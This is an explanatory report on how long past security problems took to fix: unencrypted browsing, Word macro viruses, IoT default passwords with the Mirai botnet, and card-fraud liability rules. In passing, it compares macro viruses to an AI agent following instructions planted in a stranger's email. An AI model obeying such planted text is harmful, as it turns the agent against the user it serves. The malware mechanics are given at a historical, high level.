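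Site owners had other reasons to delay. Helme, in *The encrypted web is coming*, points out that many hosting companies sold HTTPS as a premium extra, and that unencrypted advertisements could trigger warnings on a secure page. Paying for a certificate also mostly benefited visitors, by protecting their accounts from thefts they would probably never have traced to the site.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public on December 3, 2015, removed most of the cost. A program on the site's server proves that it controls the site's address, collects a free certificate and installs it. Each certificate lasts only 90 days, which encourages owners to let the program renew it too. By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million addresses. It spent only about $3 million in 2018, yet the large commercial sellers were charging at least as much as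 they had in 2015.

| Date | Share of page loads using HTTPS in Chrome |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 30–45% |
| February 2017, Windows | 63% in the United States, 36% in Japan |
| 2019 | 72–95% |
| About 2020 | 95–99% |
| 2025, public sites on Windows | 98% |

The ranges reflect differences between operating systems, and the counting method can also change the figures a great deal. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, the source of the 2017 figures, gives the example of two people who search on Google and read the same nine unencrypted results. One opens each result in a new tab, so one page load in ten uses HTTPS. The other returns to Google after each result, so half of the page loads do. The 2017 row uses a stricter count than some other published figures, so the growth between rows is approximate.

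Felt and colleagues attribute the growth of HTTPS among small sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms such as Squarespace, which added HTTPS for their customers. They did not test this experimentally, but the timing fits. Among roughly the million most visited sites, the share that supported HTTPS rose from 30% in April 2016 to 40% in February 2017. Only 10% sent visitors to the encrypted version automatically, which means many owners had the protection but had not turned it on for everyone.

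### How browser makers forced the change

Browser makers could give site owners a reason to improve security. Nearly all visitors reach a site through one of a few browsers, and a browser warning can drive them away. The owner then bears some of the harm from poor security, without a court or regulator having to step in.

The pressure on websites to encrypt their pages was mild at first. Google made HTTPS a "very lightweight" factor in its search rankings, and browser makers restricted some new features to encrypted pages. In early 2017 Firefox and Chrome began warning people who were about to enter a password or card number on an unencrypted page. In 2018 Chrome put the words "Not secure" beside the address of every unencrypted page.

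The label can't explain the whole rise, because most desktop browsing was already encrypted by February 2017. It may have helped persuade the slower sites to switch, and some of them probably did so before 2018 because browser makers had announced their plans. But progress nearly stopped from about 2020, even though the label remained. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, found that many of the remaining organisations could have switched without great difficulty but hadn't given it attention.

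*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that users often overlook the label, and that it appears only after the browser has made the unsafe connection. Google therefore moved to a stronger measure, a warning before the connection. Chrome had offered this warning since 2022, but users had to turn it on. By October 2026 Google had turned it on for everyone, so Chrome asks permission before opening an unencrypted public site. Users can still continue or switch the warning off.

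Google could hardly have made this change in 2015, when more than half of page loads could have triggered a warning. People would have learned to click through, as they do when an agent asks permission for everything. Before the 2026 change, Google tested the warning on a small share of users and found that the median user saw fewer than one a week. Cheap certificates came first and made it practical to press the site owners who still hadn't switched to HTTPS.

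Browser makers still use this power. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on December 3, announces that Chrome will stop trusting certificates whose issuers use a particular older type of key, as part of preparing for attacks by quantum computers. From March 15, 2027, visitors to sites with those certificates will see a full-page warning, which gives site owners 102 days from the announcement to replace them. The deadline required no legislation. Here the power has served people who had no practical way to bargain with each site they visited, though it would be worrying if a browser maker used it to favour its own products.

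Government played a smaller part. In 2015 the White House budget office required HTTPS on US federal websites, but the order did not cover private ones.

### From first attack to default protection

Time to repair is the time between the first public demonstration of an attack and a protection being on by default for most users. For unencrypted browsing, it was about 13 years, counting from the 2004 papers to 2017, when most desktop browsing used HTTPS without any action by the user. Chrome began warning users about the remaining sites by default nine years later.

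SQL injection has no comparable end date. Frameworks protect many new sites automatically, but nobody can say when they first protected most users. Almost 28 years after the *Phrack* article, a customer still can't tell whether a product is safe.

| | SQL injection | Unencrypted browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Mass adoption of the web | Late 1990s | Late 1990s |
| First public demonstration | December 1998 | By 2004; made easy by Firesheep in 2010 |
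| First large loss | No later than 2008 | Not known; eavesdropping is hard to trace |
| Remedy available | 1998 for some databases; 2004 for MySQL | 1994; free and automatic from December 2015 |
| Remedy on by default | In many frameworks, but no date for most users | About 2017 for most desktop browsing; Chrome's warning in 2026 |
| Binding rule | None specific to the flaw | 2015, for US federal websites only |

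## Why did macro viruses last for a quarter of a century?

Microsoft Word documents can contain small programs called macros, and from 1995 people used them to spread viruses. Microsoft had more power over this problem than browser makers had over unencrypted websites, because it could block macros itself, while browser makers needed millions of site owners to act. It still took Microsoft 27 years to block macros in files from the internet by default. Until then it relied mostly on warnings, partly because many customers used macros in their daily work.

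### Documents that carried programs

A macro automates a repetitive task, such as formatting a report. Many macros run only when the user asks, but Word also had macros that ran automatically when someone opened or closed a document. CIAC's *Winword Macro Viruses* (1996), a bulletin from the US Department of Energy's computer security team, explains how a virus could spread this way:

1. A user opens an infected document, and Word runs the virus without asking.
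2. The virus copies itself into a template that Word uses for every document.
3. When the user saves or closes another document, the virus copies itself into that one too.
4. The user passes that document to a colleague, and the process starts again on the colleague's computer.

Automatic macros were on by default and difficult to turn off. People had learned to scan programs for viruses, but few scanned documents, even though offices shared documents much more than programs.

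People opened Word documents to read them, but Word could also run macros inside them. Similarly, a person may have an agent read a stranger's email, and the agent may follow instructions planted in it. Microsoft's problem was easier in one respect, because Word can separate a document's macros from its text. It can therefore display the text without running the macros, whereas an instruction planted for an agent is part of the text.

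Researchers saw the danger early. O'Reilly's *Macro Viruses* notes that Fred Cohen and Ralf Burger discussed macro viruses in the 1980s. In 1994 Joel McNamara wrote a working one for Word but kept it secret, according to Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022).

### Concept

The first macro virus to spread widely, Concept, appeared in July 1995. It did little except copy itself and display a box containing the digit 1. Microsoft unknowingly distributed it on a CD-ROM for hardware manufacturers, and one of its product managers called the virus "a wake-up call", as The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* reported that September.

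Microsoft soon released a free tool against Concept, but it detected no other macro virus. By February 1996 CIAC knew of six, two of them damaging. Microsoft's replacement tool warned about any document that contained macros, but users had to find and install it themselves.

A 1997 survey by the National Computer Security Association (NCSA) found that the Concept virus had infected 49% of the companies it asked, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Word Concept most virulent virus ever, says NCSA* (1997). Roll's *Big Macro Attack* (1997) reports that macro viruses made up 80% of virus attacks in the same survey. An NCSA survey the year before found that a virus incident cost $8,100 and took 44 hours on average, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Costly Computer Gremlins Sneak Back*. The NCSA worked with the security industry and had some interest in publicising viruses, but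 Concept's lead over other viruses was too large for that interest to explain.

### The warning in Office 97

Office 97 came with a macro warning turned on. When a document contained macros, Word displayed a message that they might carry viruses. The instructions were to click "Enable Macros" if the user was sure the document came from a trusted source and "Disable Macros" if not, according to Microsoft's *WD97* support article.

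The warning had technical faults. According to a second article in Microsoft's *WD97* series, it appeared even for documents whose macros the user had deleted. Until Microsoft issued a patch, it did not appear when the macros were in a template linked to the document. Users could also switch it off altogether.

Infections kept rising. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Viruses Breed Macro-Level Headaches for Companies* (1999) puts the monthly infection rate for viruses of all kinds at about 10 per 1,000 computers in 1996, 21 in 1997 and 32 in 1998. Concept was still the most common virus in 1997–98. The warning clearly wasn't enough, but these figures don't prove it was useless, because many people still had older versions of Word and the rate might have risen faster without it.

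### Melissa and ILOVEYOU

On March 26, 1999, the Melissa virus began arriving in Word documents attached to emails. CERT/CC (1999), a computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, found that it ran as soon as a user opened the document with macros enabled. It lowered Word's security settings so that later macros would run without a warning. It then mailed itself to the first 50 entries in each address book it could read in Outlook, Microsoft's mail program.

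One wrong click therefore also removed the protection against the next virus. Melissa also made the warning's advice almost useless, because the document came from someone the recipient knew and probably trusted. It sometimes sent out the victim's own documents, which could leak private information.

Melissa overloaded mail servers at more than 300 companies and government agencies, including Microsoft, and disrupted about one million email accounts, according to HSToday's *An $80 Million Cyber Crime in 1999 Foreshadowed Modern Threats*. The FBI estimated the cost of clean-up and repairs at $80 million, while Check Point Research gives a figure of $1.1 billion. These estimates work out to about $80 and $1,100 per disrupted account. The lower one is easier to believe, because Melissa didn't normally delete files and specialists mostly contained it within days.

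ILOVEYOU followed in May 2000. It was a script, a small program attached to the email, rather than a macro inside a document. But it exploited the same trust, since it typically came from someone the recipient knew, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000), testimony from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Once opened, it mailed itself to everyone in the address book and destroyed picture and sound files.

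Nextgov's *Love bloomed amid bureacracy* (2000) reported estimates of 47 million infected computers and at least $6 billion in damage, or about $128 per computer. Another estimate put the damage to North American businesses at about $950 million. Both damage estimates appeared within weeks of the outbreak, before anyone could add up repair bills, so they are little more than guesses about the value of lost working time.

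### The Trustworthy Computing memo

In 2001 two worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves, attacked Microsoft products. The worms, Code Red and Nimda, led some customers to reconsider using Microsoft's web server, IIS, according to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). Customers had been "loudly complaining" about security for some time, according to an analyst at the research firm IDC quoted in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002).

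On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates told every Microsoft employee by email that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. He wrote that Microsoft had won customers by adding features, but that when a feature conflicted with security, "we need to choose security". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo and mocked its main example, a change to Outlook that limited email viruses, saying Microsoft had made this simple change only after "years of grinding public humiliation". Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) considered trustworthiness a worthy goal but said Microsoft would have to earn trust.

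The memo did change how Microsoft wrote software. About 7,000 programmers were to stop development in February 2002 for security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*. In 2003 Microsoft began releasing security fixes on a regular day, known as Patch Tuesday. It also created the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security checks for each stage of a product's development, and published it in 2008. James Forshaw, an outside researcher, wrote for Microsoft's anniversary article that exploitable bugs had become harder to find over 20 years, though there were more places to look. Microsoft chose the article's contributors, but Forshaw was in a good position to judge because he had made a career of finding such bugs.

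None of this removed the danger from macros, because Word was running them as its designers intended. A programmer can fix a bug without taking anything away from honest customers, but stopping macros would have disrupted companies that depended on them for invoices.

### How the warnings got weaker

Dormann (2016) compared the macro warnings in successive versions of Office in *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?* and found that the warnings became safer after Office 97 but later became more dangerous.

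| Version of Office | What the warning looked like | How a user could run the macros from it |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | A box that explained the risk | One click |
| 2000, XP and 2003 | A less informative box | No button for this |
| 2007 | A vague bar, with the risk explained one click further on | Open the options, choose to enable, confirm |
| 2010 and 2013 | A bar that did not explain the risk | One click on "Enable Content" |

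Microsoft replaced the box with a bar so that people could keep working. Before Office 2007, they couldn't work on a document until they had answered the warning, and Microsoft's *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* lists keeping users productive as one of its principles. Dormann also suspects that Microsoft wanted to reduce "dialog fatigue", which is much like agent users' approval fatigue. But by 2010 the easiest response to the bar was to enable macros, which was also the dangerous response.

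Macro viruses declined after 2000 and returned in the early 2010s, which fits Dormann's comparison. That comparison is one expert's reading of the screens, though, not a test of how users behaved. Check Point Research instead explains the decline by saying that crime had become a business and macros were poor at recording passwords or card numbers. It also credits Protected View, which Microsoft added in 2010 to open risky documents in a sandbox, a closed environment where macros can't run.

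Criminals then found that a macro only had to download another program, which could do the stealing. To get past the warnings, they put a picture in the document telling readers to click the button to see the contents, and tens of thousands did. By then, users had learned not to open emailed programs, and unknown bugs in Word were expensive to buy, so persuading people to click was probably the cheapest method left.

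Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* reported that 98% of the threats aimed at Office in its business customers' email used macros. This figure counted detections, not successful infections. The new feature blocked macros in files from the internet, and users could not override it. But it was off until a company's administrator turned it on, and home users had no administrator to do that. In June 2016 the US government published a warning, CISA's *Increased Risks from Macro-Based Malware* (2016), but it only gave advice.

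### The block of 2022

On February 7, 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros from the internet by default for everyone. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains how this works. Windows attaches a label, the Mark of the Web, to files that arrive by download or email. When someone opens a labelled document, Office checks for exceptions, such as a digital signature from a publisher the user trusts or a company policy that allows macros. If it finds none, it blocks the macros and shows a banner with no "Enable Content" button. Users can still remove the label in the file's properties.

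Businesses could therefore keep using macros in their own documents, as Sophos' *That didn't last* points out. Some evidently still had trouble. On July 7 Microsoft withdrew the change "based on feedback". AskWoody's *Dear Microsoft, don’t give up on this please!* (2022) guessed that the feedback had come from big businesses. Microsoft resumed the change on July 27, as Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022) reported. Companies on the slowest update schedule got the block in January 2023. It applies only to Office on Windows.

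Criminals didn't wait for the release. The security company Proofpoint counted the email campaigns it analysed between October 2021, when Microsoft announced a similar block on an older type of Excel macro, and June 2022. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) gives these results:

| Type of attachment | Change, October 2021 to June 2022 |
|---|---|
| Documents with macros | Down about 66% |
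| Container files and Windows shortcuts together | Up nearly 175% |
| ISO files, one kind of container | Up more than 150% |
| Windows shortcuts alone | Up 1,675% |

Campaigns using the main type of macro fell from just under 70 to just over 21, according to Computer Weekly. At that time, a document extracted from a container file, which holds other files, could arrive without the Mark of the Web. A shortcut can start a program without any macro.

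The measurements end a month before Microsoft released the block for good, so most of the fall was a response to Microsoft's plans rather than the block itself. A few large criminal groups can also change the totals a lot. Proofpoint did not measure how many people lost money, so the figures don't show whether attacks as a whole became less successful. They suggest that criminals expected the block to hurt them far more than the old warnings had, because otherwise they had no reason to change a method that worked. More recently, Proofpoint found malicious links in email four times as often as malicious attachments, according to ITPro's *Malicious URLs overtake email attachments as the biggest malware threat*.

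### Why one company's decision took so long

A warning leaves the decision to the person who knows least about the file, and an attacker needs only some users to decide wrongly. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro says in TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default* that "a user will click on any warning". A safe default protects people who pay no attention, and only those who need the risky feature, who may be few, have to make an effort. Dormann imagines a company of 10,000 people in which ten need macros, and sees no sense in letting the other 9,990 run them.

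Microsoft could have changed the macro default for nearly every Office user on Windows years earlier, while no single company could do the same for SQL injection. But the dominance that gave Microsoft this power also weakened its reasons to use it. A customer with years of work stored in Office macros couldn't easily leave over security, and would complain at once if those macros stopped working. Web servers were easier to replace, and within months of Code Red and Nimda, Microsoft started a programme to make IIS secure by default.

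The repair came in July 2022, 27 years after Concept. A more generous count would treat the missing button in Office 2000 as a first repair, which came after about four years, but Microsoft later undid it.

| | Macro viruses |
|---|---|
| Mass adoption | Early 1990s, for Word on Windows |
| First public demonstration | July 1995 (Concept) |
| First large loss | March 1999 (Melissa) |
| Remedy available | 1999, as a setting in Word 2000; 2016 for blocking only files from the internet |
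| Remedy on by default | July 2022; January 2023 for the slowest business updates |
| Binding rule | None known; the US warning of 2016 was advice |

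## Why did connected devices stay insecure until laws arrived?

Microsoft could eventually block macros by changing one product, but no single company had that power over connected devices, the household equipment that links to the internet, such as cameras, routers and video recorders. The many companies that made them often never updated a device after selling it, and some closed while people were still using their products. The best-known flaw was a default password shared by every unit of a model. Manufacturers could have removed it cheaply, but lawmakers in California, the UK and the EU eventually had to require them to.

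### Cheap to build, costly to maintain

A maker that gives every camera the same password can load identical software onto all of them and print one manual. Unique passwords require a separate setting and label for each camera. *Best Practices for IoT Security* (2020) rates unique passwords as fairly easy to implement and highly effective, so careful makers should already be using them, and suggests that other makers may need regulation.

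Updates are a bigger expense because they continue after the sale. If a maker earned $3 on a $30 camera and spent 50 cents a year updating it (invented numbers), six years of updates would use up the profit. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (Kang, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people expect to keep such devices for about ten years. Even makers that issued updates were slow. *AutoFirm* (2024), a study of the software inside devices, found that they took about 1.34 years on average to replace a component that had a known flaw.

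Buyers could not reward the better makers because they could not identify them. In *Am I Just Dumb?*, Van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026) gave 28 people in the Netherlands two common pieces of government advice, to change the default password and to check for updates. Each person tried to follow both on three of six bestselling devices. In 33 of the 84 password attempts, they found no password setting. In another 50, they found only the password for their online vendor account, and in 49 of those they wrongly concluded they had followed the advice. Participants established whether the device was up to date in fewer than half of the update attempts.

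Participants had about ten minutes for each task, so some owners might do better at home. But participants had the device in front of them and were trying to secure it, while a shopper usually has only a box or a web page to go by.

Some makers also close and can no longer fix flaws in their products. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qardio, which sold heart and blood pressure monitors, stopped shipping products in late 2024 but apparently kept taking orders until August 2025. Researchers had found several flaws in its apps and its blood pressure monitor.

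### How Mirai spread

In 2012 somebody used default passwords to take over about 420,000 devices and form the Carna botnet. A botnet is a group of hijacked machines that one person or group controls. Four years later Mirai used the same weakness to attack other people's services. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, reconstructed how it worked:

1. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for other devices that accepted remote logins.
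2. When it found one, it tried ten combinations of username and password, chosen at random from a list of 62.
3. If one worked, it reported the device to the attacker's server, and another program logged in and installed Mirai.
4. The newly infected device joined the search while it waited for orders to attack.

If a device used one of the 62 username and password combinations, and each was equally likely to be tried, one visit from an infected device had about a 16% chance of success. A failed attempt took the attacker almost no effort, and another infected device could soon try again. Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the password unchanged, so Mirai could infect it again.

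Mirai infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000, and peaked at 600,000 in late November 2016. The peak came after a new version began exploiting a flaw in home routers, so shared passwords don't explain it. That version knocked about 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers offline, according to Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. The company could update the routers automatically and repaired them quickly. Unique passwords would not have prevented this attack, so devices needed automatic updates too.

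### Who bore the harm

Mirai's operators used it to knock other computers offline by flooding them with traffic. On October 21, 2016, they attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the addresses of websites, and many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit or Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues checked 107,464 internet addresses that took part in the attack and found that they had already seen 71% of them spreading Mirai. The attackers were probably aiming at Sony's PlayStation network, which also used Dyn, and not at the other sites.

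Neither the owners nor the makers of the infected cameras had much reason to act. Most infected devices appear to have sent less than 250 bytes a second while searching for others to infect, which few people would notice, and the makers had already been paid. Dyn and the people who couldn't use Netflix had neither bought nor sold the devices, which makes Mirai an unusually clear case of an externality.

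Victims were often in a different country from the owners of the infected devices. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infected devices, while half of the targets were in the United States. An American victim would have had trouble identifying the owners, let alone suing them or the makers. Attackers could also hire a botnet cheaply. Bursztein reports that the operator of one version of the botnet confessed to taking $10,000 from a Liberian internet provider to attack its competitors.

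Internet providers were better placed to help. Between September 2016 and February 2017, the number of Mirai-infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5%. Antonakakis and colleagues think some providers may have acted against Mirai, but they did not confirm this. A provider can block the traffic that spreads an infection, but it gains little when the victims are on other networks, and the devices remain vulnerable even after the traffic is blocked.

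### From single cases to rules for everyone

The United States had no law on device security, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relied on its general power against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2013 it accused TRENDnet of advertising its home cameras as secure when strangers could watch their live video. Hackers had posted links to the video from nearly 700 cameras in January 2012. A settlement finalised in 2014 required TRENDnet to run a security programme and undergo outside assessments for 20 years, but imposed no fine.

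The FTC sued D-Link in January 2017, less than three months after the attack on Dyn. It alleged that D-Link's routers and cameras had easily preventable flaws, including fixed login details built into the camera software. A judge dismissed the unfairness claim that September because the FTC had not identified any consumer who had been harmed, though some deception claims survived. D-Link settled in July 2019 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to test products before release, provide automatic updates and accept outside assessments for ten years. The case took two and a half years, bound one company, and showed how hard it can be to penalise insecurity when nobody can trace the harm to a particular product.

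California's SB-327, in force since January 1, 2020, requires manufacturers to put "reasonable" security features in connected devices sold in the state. A device that people can log in to from outside the home network meets this standard if it has a unique preset password or makes the owner create a new login before first use. Only government lawyers can enforce the law, so victims can't sue under it.

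The UK went further with rules that took effect on April 29, 2024, according to Mishcon de Reya's *New connectable products regime* (2024). The rules ban shared default passwords and require makers to provide a way to report flaws. Makers must also state how long they will provide security updates, but there is no minimum, so a short period is legal if disclosed. Retailers have duties too, which gives regulators someone to approach when the maker is abroad.

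The EU's radio-equipment rules took effect on August 1, 2025, a year late because technical standards were not ready. Under them, wireless devices that connect to the internet must not harm networks, which directly addresses attacks like Mirai's. Many must also protect personal data, and those that handle money must guard against fraud.

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which became EU law in December 2024, extends such duties to most connected products and to software, possibly including some AI agents. Its first duties began on September 11, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available,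 according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within one month.

The CRA's main duties apply from December 11, 2027. Makers will have to ship products with secure default settings and provide free security updates, automatically where applicable. Updates must normally continue for at least five years, but *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR* (2025) notes that vague wording seems to allow less in some cases. In October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced a negotiating position, not yet law, on simplifying cyber reporting. *Cyber Resilience Act*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the September duties, still gives December 11, 2027 for the rest.

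### The voluntary label

In March 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up the Cyber Trust Mark, a label that makers could apply for, to help shoppers recognise safer wireless devices. It chose UL Solutions, a testing company, to lead the programme, but paused the work in June 2025 over UL's joint venture and testing sites in China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). UL withdrew in December 2025.

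Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) reports that Anne Neuberger, a cybersecurity adviser in the Biden White House, had objected that the FCC could simply require UL to test devices outside China. The FCC appointed ioXt Alliance as the programme's new leader in April 2026 (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026), and was still finalising the programme two years after creating it.

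Even a working label would do little for a victim like Dyn, because buyers who care only about price can ignore it, and the makers who sell to them don't have to apply for it.

### Did the laws work?

Panesar and colleagues check each year whether makers of popular devices have a public way to report flaws, which UK rules now require. In 2018, 9.7% had one, compared with 40.5% of 491 makers in 2025. The share rose by about four percentage points a year from 2018 to 2022, then jumped from 24.0% to 35.6% between 2023 and 2024, when the UK rules took effect. Some makers' policies now name the UK law. The timing suggests the law helped, but the list of makers changes each year, so the law's effect is hard to isolate.

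Only 27.7% of makers passed a stricter test, based on the UK law, that also required them to say how quickly they would respond. The list is worldwide and includes makers that may not sell in the UK, so this figure doesn't measure compliance there. A better indication is that every popular maker sampled at three UK retailers had a reporting policy, compared with only 16 of the 68 makers new to the worldwide list. However, having a policy doesn't prove that a maker fixes the problems reported to it.

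The evidence on passwords is encouraging but thin. Van Harten and colleagues found no shared default password on any of their six devices. The only preset device password they found was a printer's, and it was unique to that printer. They chose the devices in January 2025, so the devices went on sale before the EU's radio rules applied. Makers may have been preparing for those rules, or selling the same models in California and the UK. All six devices were bestsellers, so they are weak evidence about the cheapest cameras from obscure brands.

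There is little public sign of penalties in the UK. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), which is the regulator, groups its published enforcement actions for the year to March 2026 under construction products and product safety, with none for device security. It may have settled device security cases without publicity. According to Squire Patton Boggs, OPSS resolved more than 14,000 cases across all products that year, mostly through advice.

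Botnets have not shrunk. In late 2025 the internet company Cloudflare estimated that one called Aisuru controlled between one and four million devices, and measured an attack of 29.7 terabits per second. Mirai's attack on the journalist Brian Krebs, a record at the time for a publicly known victim, reached 0.6 terabits per second. The number of connected devices also grew, from 8.4 billion in 2017, according to Computerworld, to about 21.1 billion in 2025, according to Kang and colleagues. If Aisuru controlled one million devices, the largest botnet grew more slowly than the number of connected devices; if it controlled four million, the largest botnet grew much faster.

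This doesn't show that the password rules failed. Much of Aisuru's growth came through software flaws, a shift that Antonakakis and colleagues had predicted, and the EU requirement to provide updates doesn't apply yet. Comparing infection rates for devices made before and after the laws would be a much better test, but nobody appears to have done it.

### Devices that nobody will repair

Laws on new products don't remove old ones from people's homes. The CRA's main duties won't cover devices that reached the market before December 2027 unless their makers substantially change them, though its reporting duties will. Kang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found more than 2 million devices still in use after their makers had ended support.

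They also examined 61,500 Android apps, mostly for controlling devices, that their makers had withdrawn or not updated for two years. About 74% contained components with publicly recorded flaws. Not all such flaws are exploitable, and in a sample of 100 apps that their software had classed as device apps, 33 were not device apps. Abandoned apps can also be dangerous even if their code has no known flaws, because when a maker stops paying for its web address, anyone can register it and get a valid certificate. An app that still reports to that address could then send a stranger data showing when the front door is locked and when the family is usually out.

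The UK banned shared passwords on new devices about 12 years after Carna. If people keep devices for ten years, some sold before the ban will still be in use in 2034.

| | Connected devices |
|---|---|
| Mass adoption | Mid-2010s; 8.4 billion devices by 2017 |
| First public demonstration | Carna botnet, 2012 |
| First large loss | September and October 2016 (Mirai) |
| Remedy available | Before 2012 for unique passwords, which needed no new technology |
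| Remedy on by default | No date for most users; unique passwords on the six bestsellers tested can't be confirmed, but none had a shared one in 2025 |
| Binding rule | January 2020 in California; April 2024 in the UK; August 2025 in the EU, with updates required from December 2027 |

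## Does making someone else pay for losses speed up repair?

The companies that could have secured websites, Word macros and household cameras earlier rarely paid for the harm from the delay. Moore and Anderson (2011) argue that this mismatch between who can prevent harm and who pays for it is a general cause of insecurity. If so, making those companies pay should speed up repair. Payment fraud is the best test because lawmakers and card networks have changed who bears the losses several times, and the losses are usually counted. Companies that became liable for card fraud and scams generally improved their security within a few years, but some fraud moved to payments the new rules didn't cover.

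### Refunds for unauthorised payments

In 1970 the US Congress limited a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. In 1978 it extended similar protection to electronic transfers, including cash machine withdrawals, but made the limit depend on how quickly the customer reports the problem. A customer who reports a lost card within two business days of noticing loses at most $50, while one who takes longer can lose up to $500. A customer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of it appearing on a statement can lose everything the thief takes after those 60 days.

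The 1978 law also made the bank prove that the customer had authorised a disputed withdrawal. This matters as much as the dollar limits, because customers can't inspect a bank's computers. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) compares the United States, where banks had to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer had committed fraud, with Britain, where banks denied that their systems were ever at fault. British banks told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

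This attitude kept British banks from learning about their own weaknesses. Most disputed withdrawals took place near the customer's home or work. The banks argued that a computer fault would have scattered them around the country, so the customer must have been careless. But bank employees who stole cards and PINs also used nearby machines. A central record of complaints might have revealed the pattern, but the banks kept none, and dishonest employees had little reason to fear getting caught.

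In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made each day. During a lawsuit by hundreds of customers, the figure rose in stages to one in 34,000, more than 40 times the original rate. Anderson, an expert for the customers, guessed one in 10,000. His guess may have been biased in their favor, but the official figure was clearly unreliable.

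Being liable for fraud did not make US banks thorough about security. At least 1,000 US banks processed their own card transactions, but by late 1990 only 300 processing centres had bought the hardware that protects PINs from a bank's own programmers. In *Security Economics* (2012), Anderson recalls wondering why US banks spent less on security than British banks even though they bore more of the losses from fraud. Varian answered that British banks, shielded from losses, had become careless and suffered an epidemic of fraud.

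That explanation is plausible, but the two countries differ in many ways besides their refund rules, and the 1993 paper doesn't compare their fraud rates directly. The paper makes a stronger case that a bank that must pay for disputed withdrawals has a reason to find out what caused them. Dishonest claims also cost an average US bank only about $15,000 a year.

### The chip-card deadline

A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces different data each time. Britain began moving to chip cards in 2002 and had nearly finished by 2006, but US card networks did not announce their plans until 2011 and 2012.

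American banks bore most of the losses from counterfeit fraud during those years, but this wasn't enough to make them adopt chip cards. One likely reason is that a chip card is little use in a shop that can't read it. Merchants would have had to buy new terminals, while most of the savings would have gone to the banks.

The networks solved this by making the side that lagged behind pay. As Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, explain, the bank that issued a card had generally paid for in-person fraud. From October 1, 2015, the rule for counterfeit cards was:

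| | Merchant can read chips | Merchant can't read chips |
|---|---|---|
| Bank has issued a chip card | Bank pays | Merchant pays |
| Bank has not issued a chip card | Bank pays | Bank pays |

The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, points out that no government required the change. The networks wrote it into their own rules and gave petrol stations several more years.

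Some merchants were not ready. In May 2015, the Chicago Fed (2015), a regional branch of the US central bank, reported that a third of small businesses surveyed had never heard of the chip standard. Others bought terminals in time but couldn't get them certified, so they still had to pay for fraud. In the first year after the change, merchants' loss rate on in-person signature purchases was six times its earlier level. They lost more than $9 per $10,000 of magnetic-stripe sales, compared with about two cents per $10,000 when a chip terminal read a chip card. Hayashi and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the new rule, because the overall fraud rate on magnetic-stripe purchases had not increased.

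At the average rate, a shop with $1 million of magnetic-stripe sales would lose about $900 a year, which would soon pay for a few terminals. The number of US locations accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 2.7 million in December 2017, or about six in ten stores, according to ATM Marketplace's *Visa charts 70 percent drop in card present fraud post-EMV* (2018). By June 2019 it was 3.7 million, or 80% of storefronts.

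Visa (2019) found that counterfeit fraud, measured in dollars, fell by 62% across all US merchants between September 2015 and March 2019, and by 87% at those that had fully upgraded. Visa had promoted the chips and chose which figures to publish, but a central bank survey also found a fall in the first year. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, report these estimates:

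| Card fraud | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote, mostly online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |
| Total per $10,000 spent | $13.55 | $13.46 |

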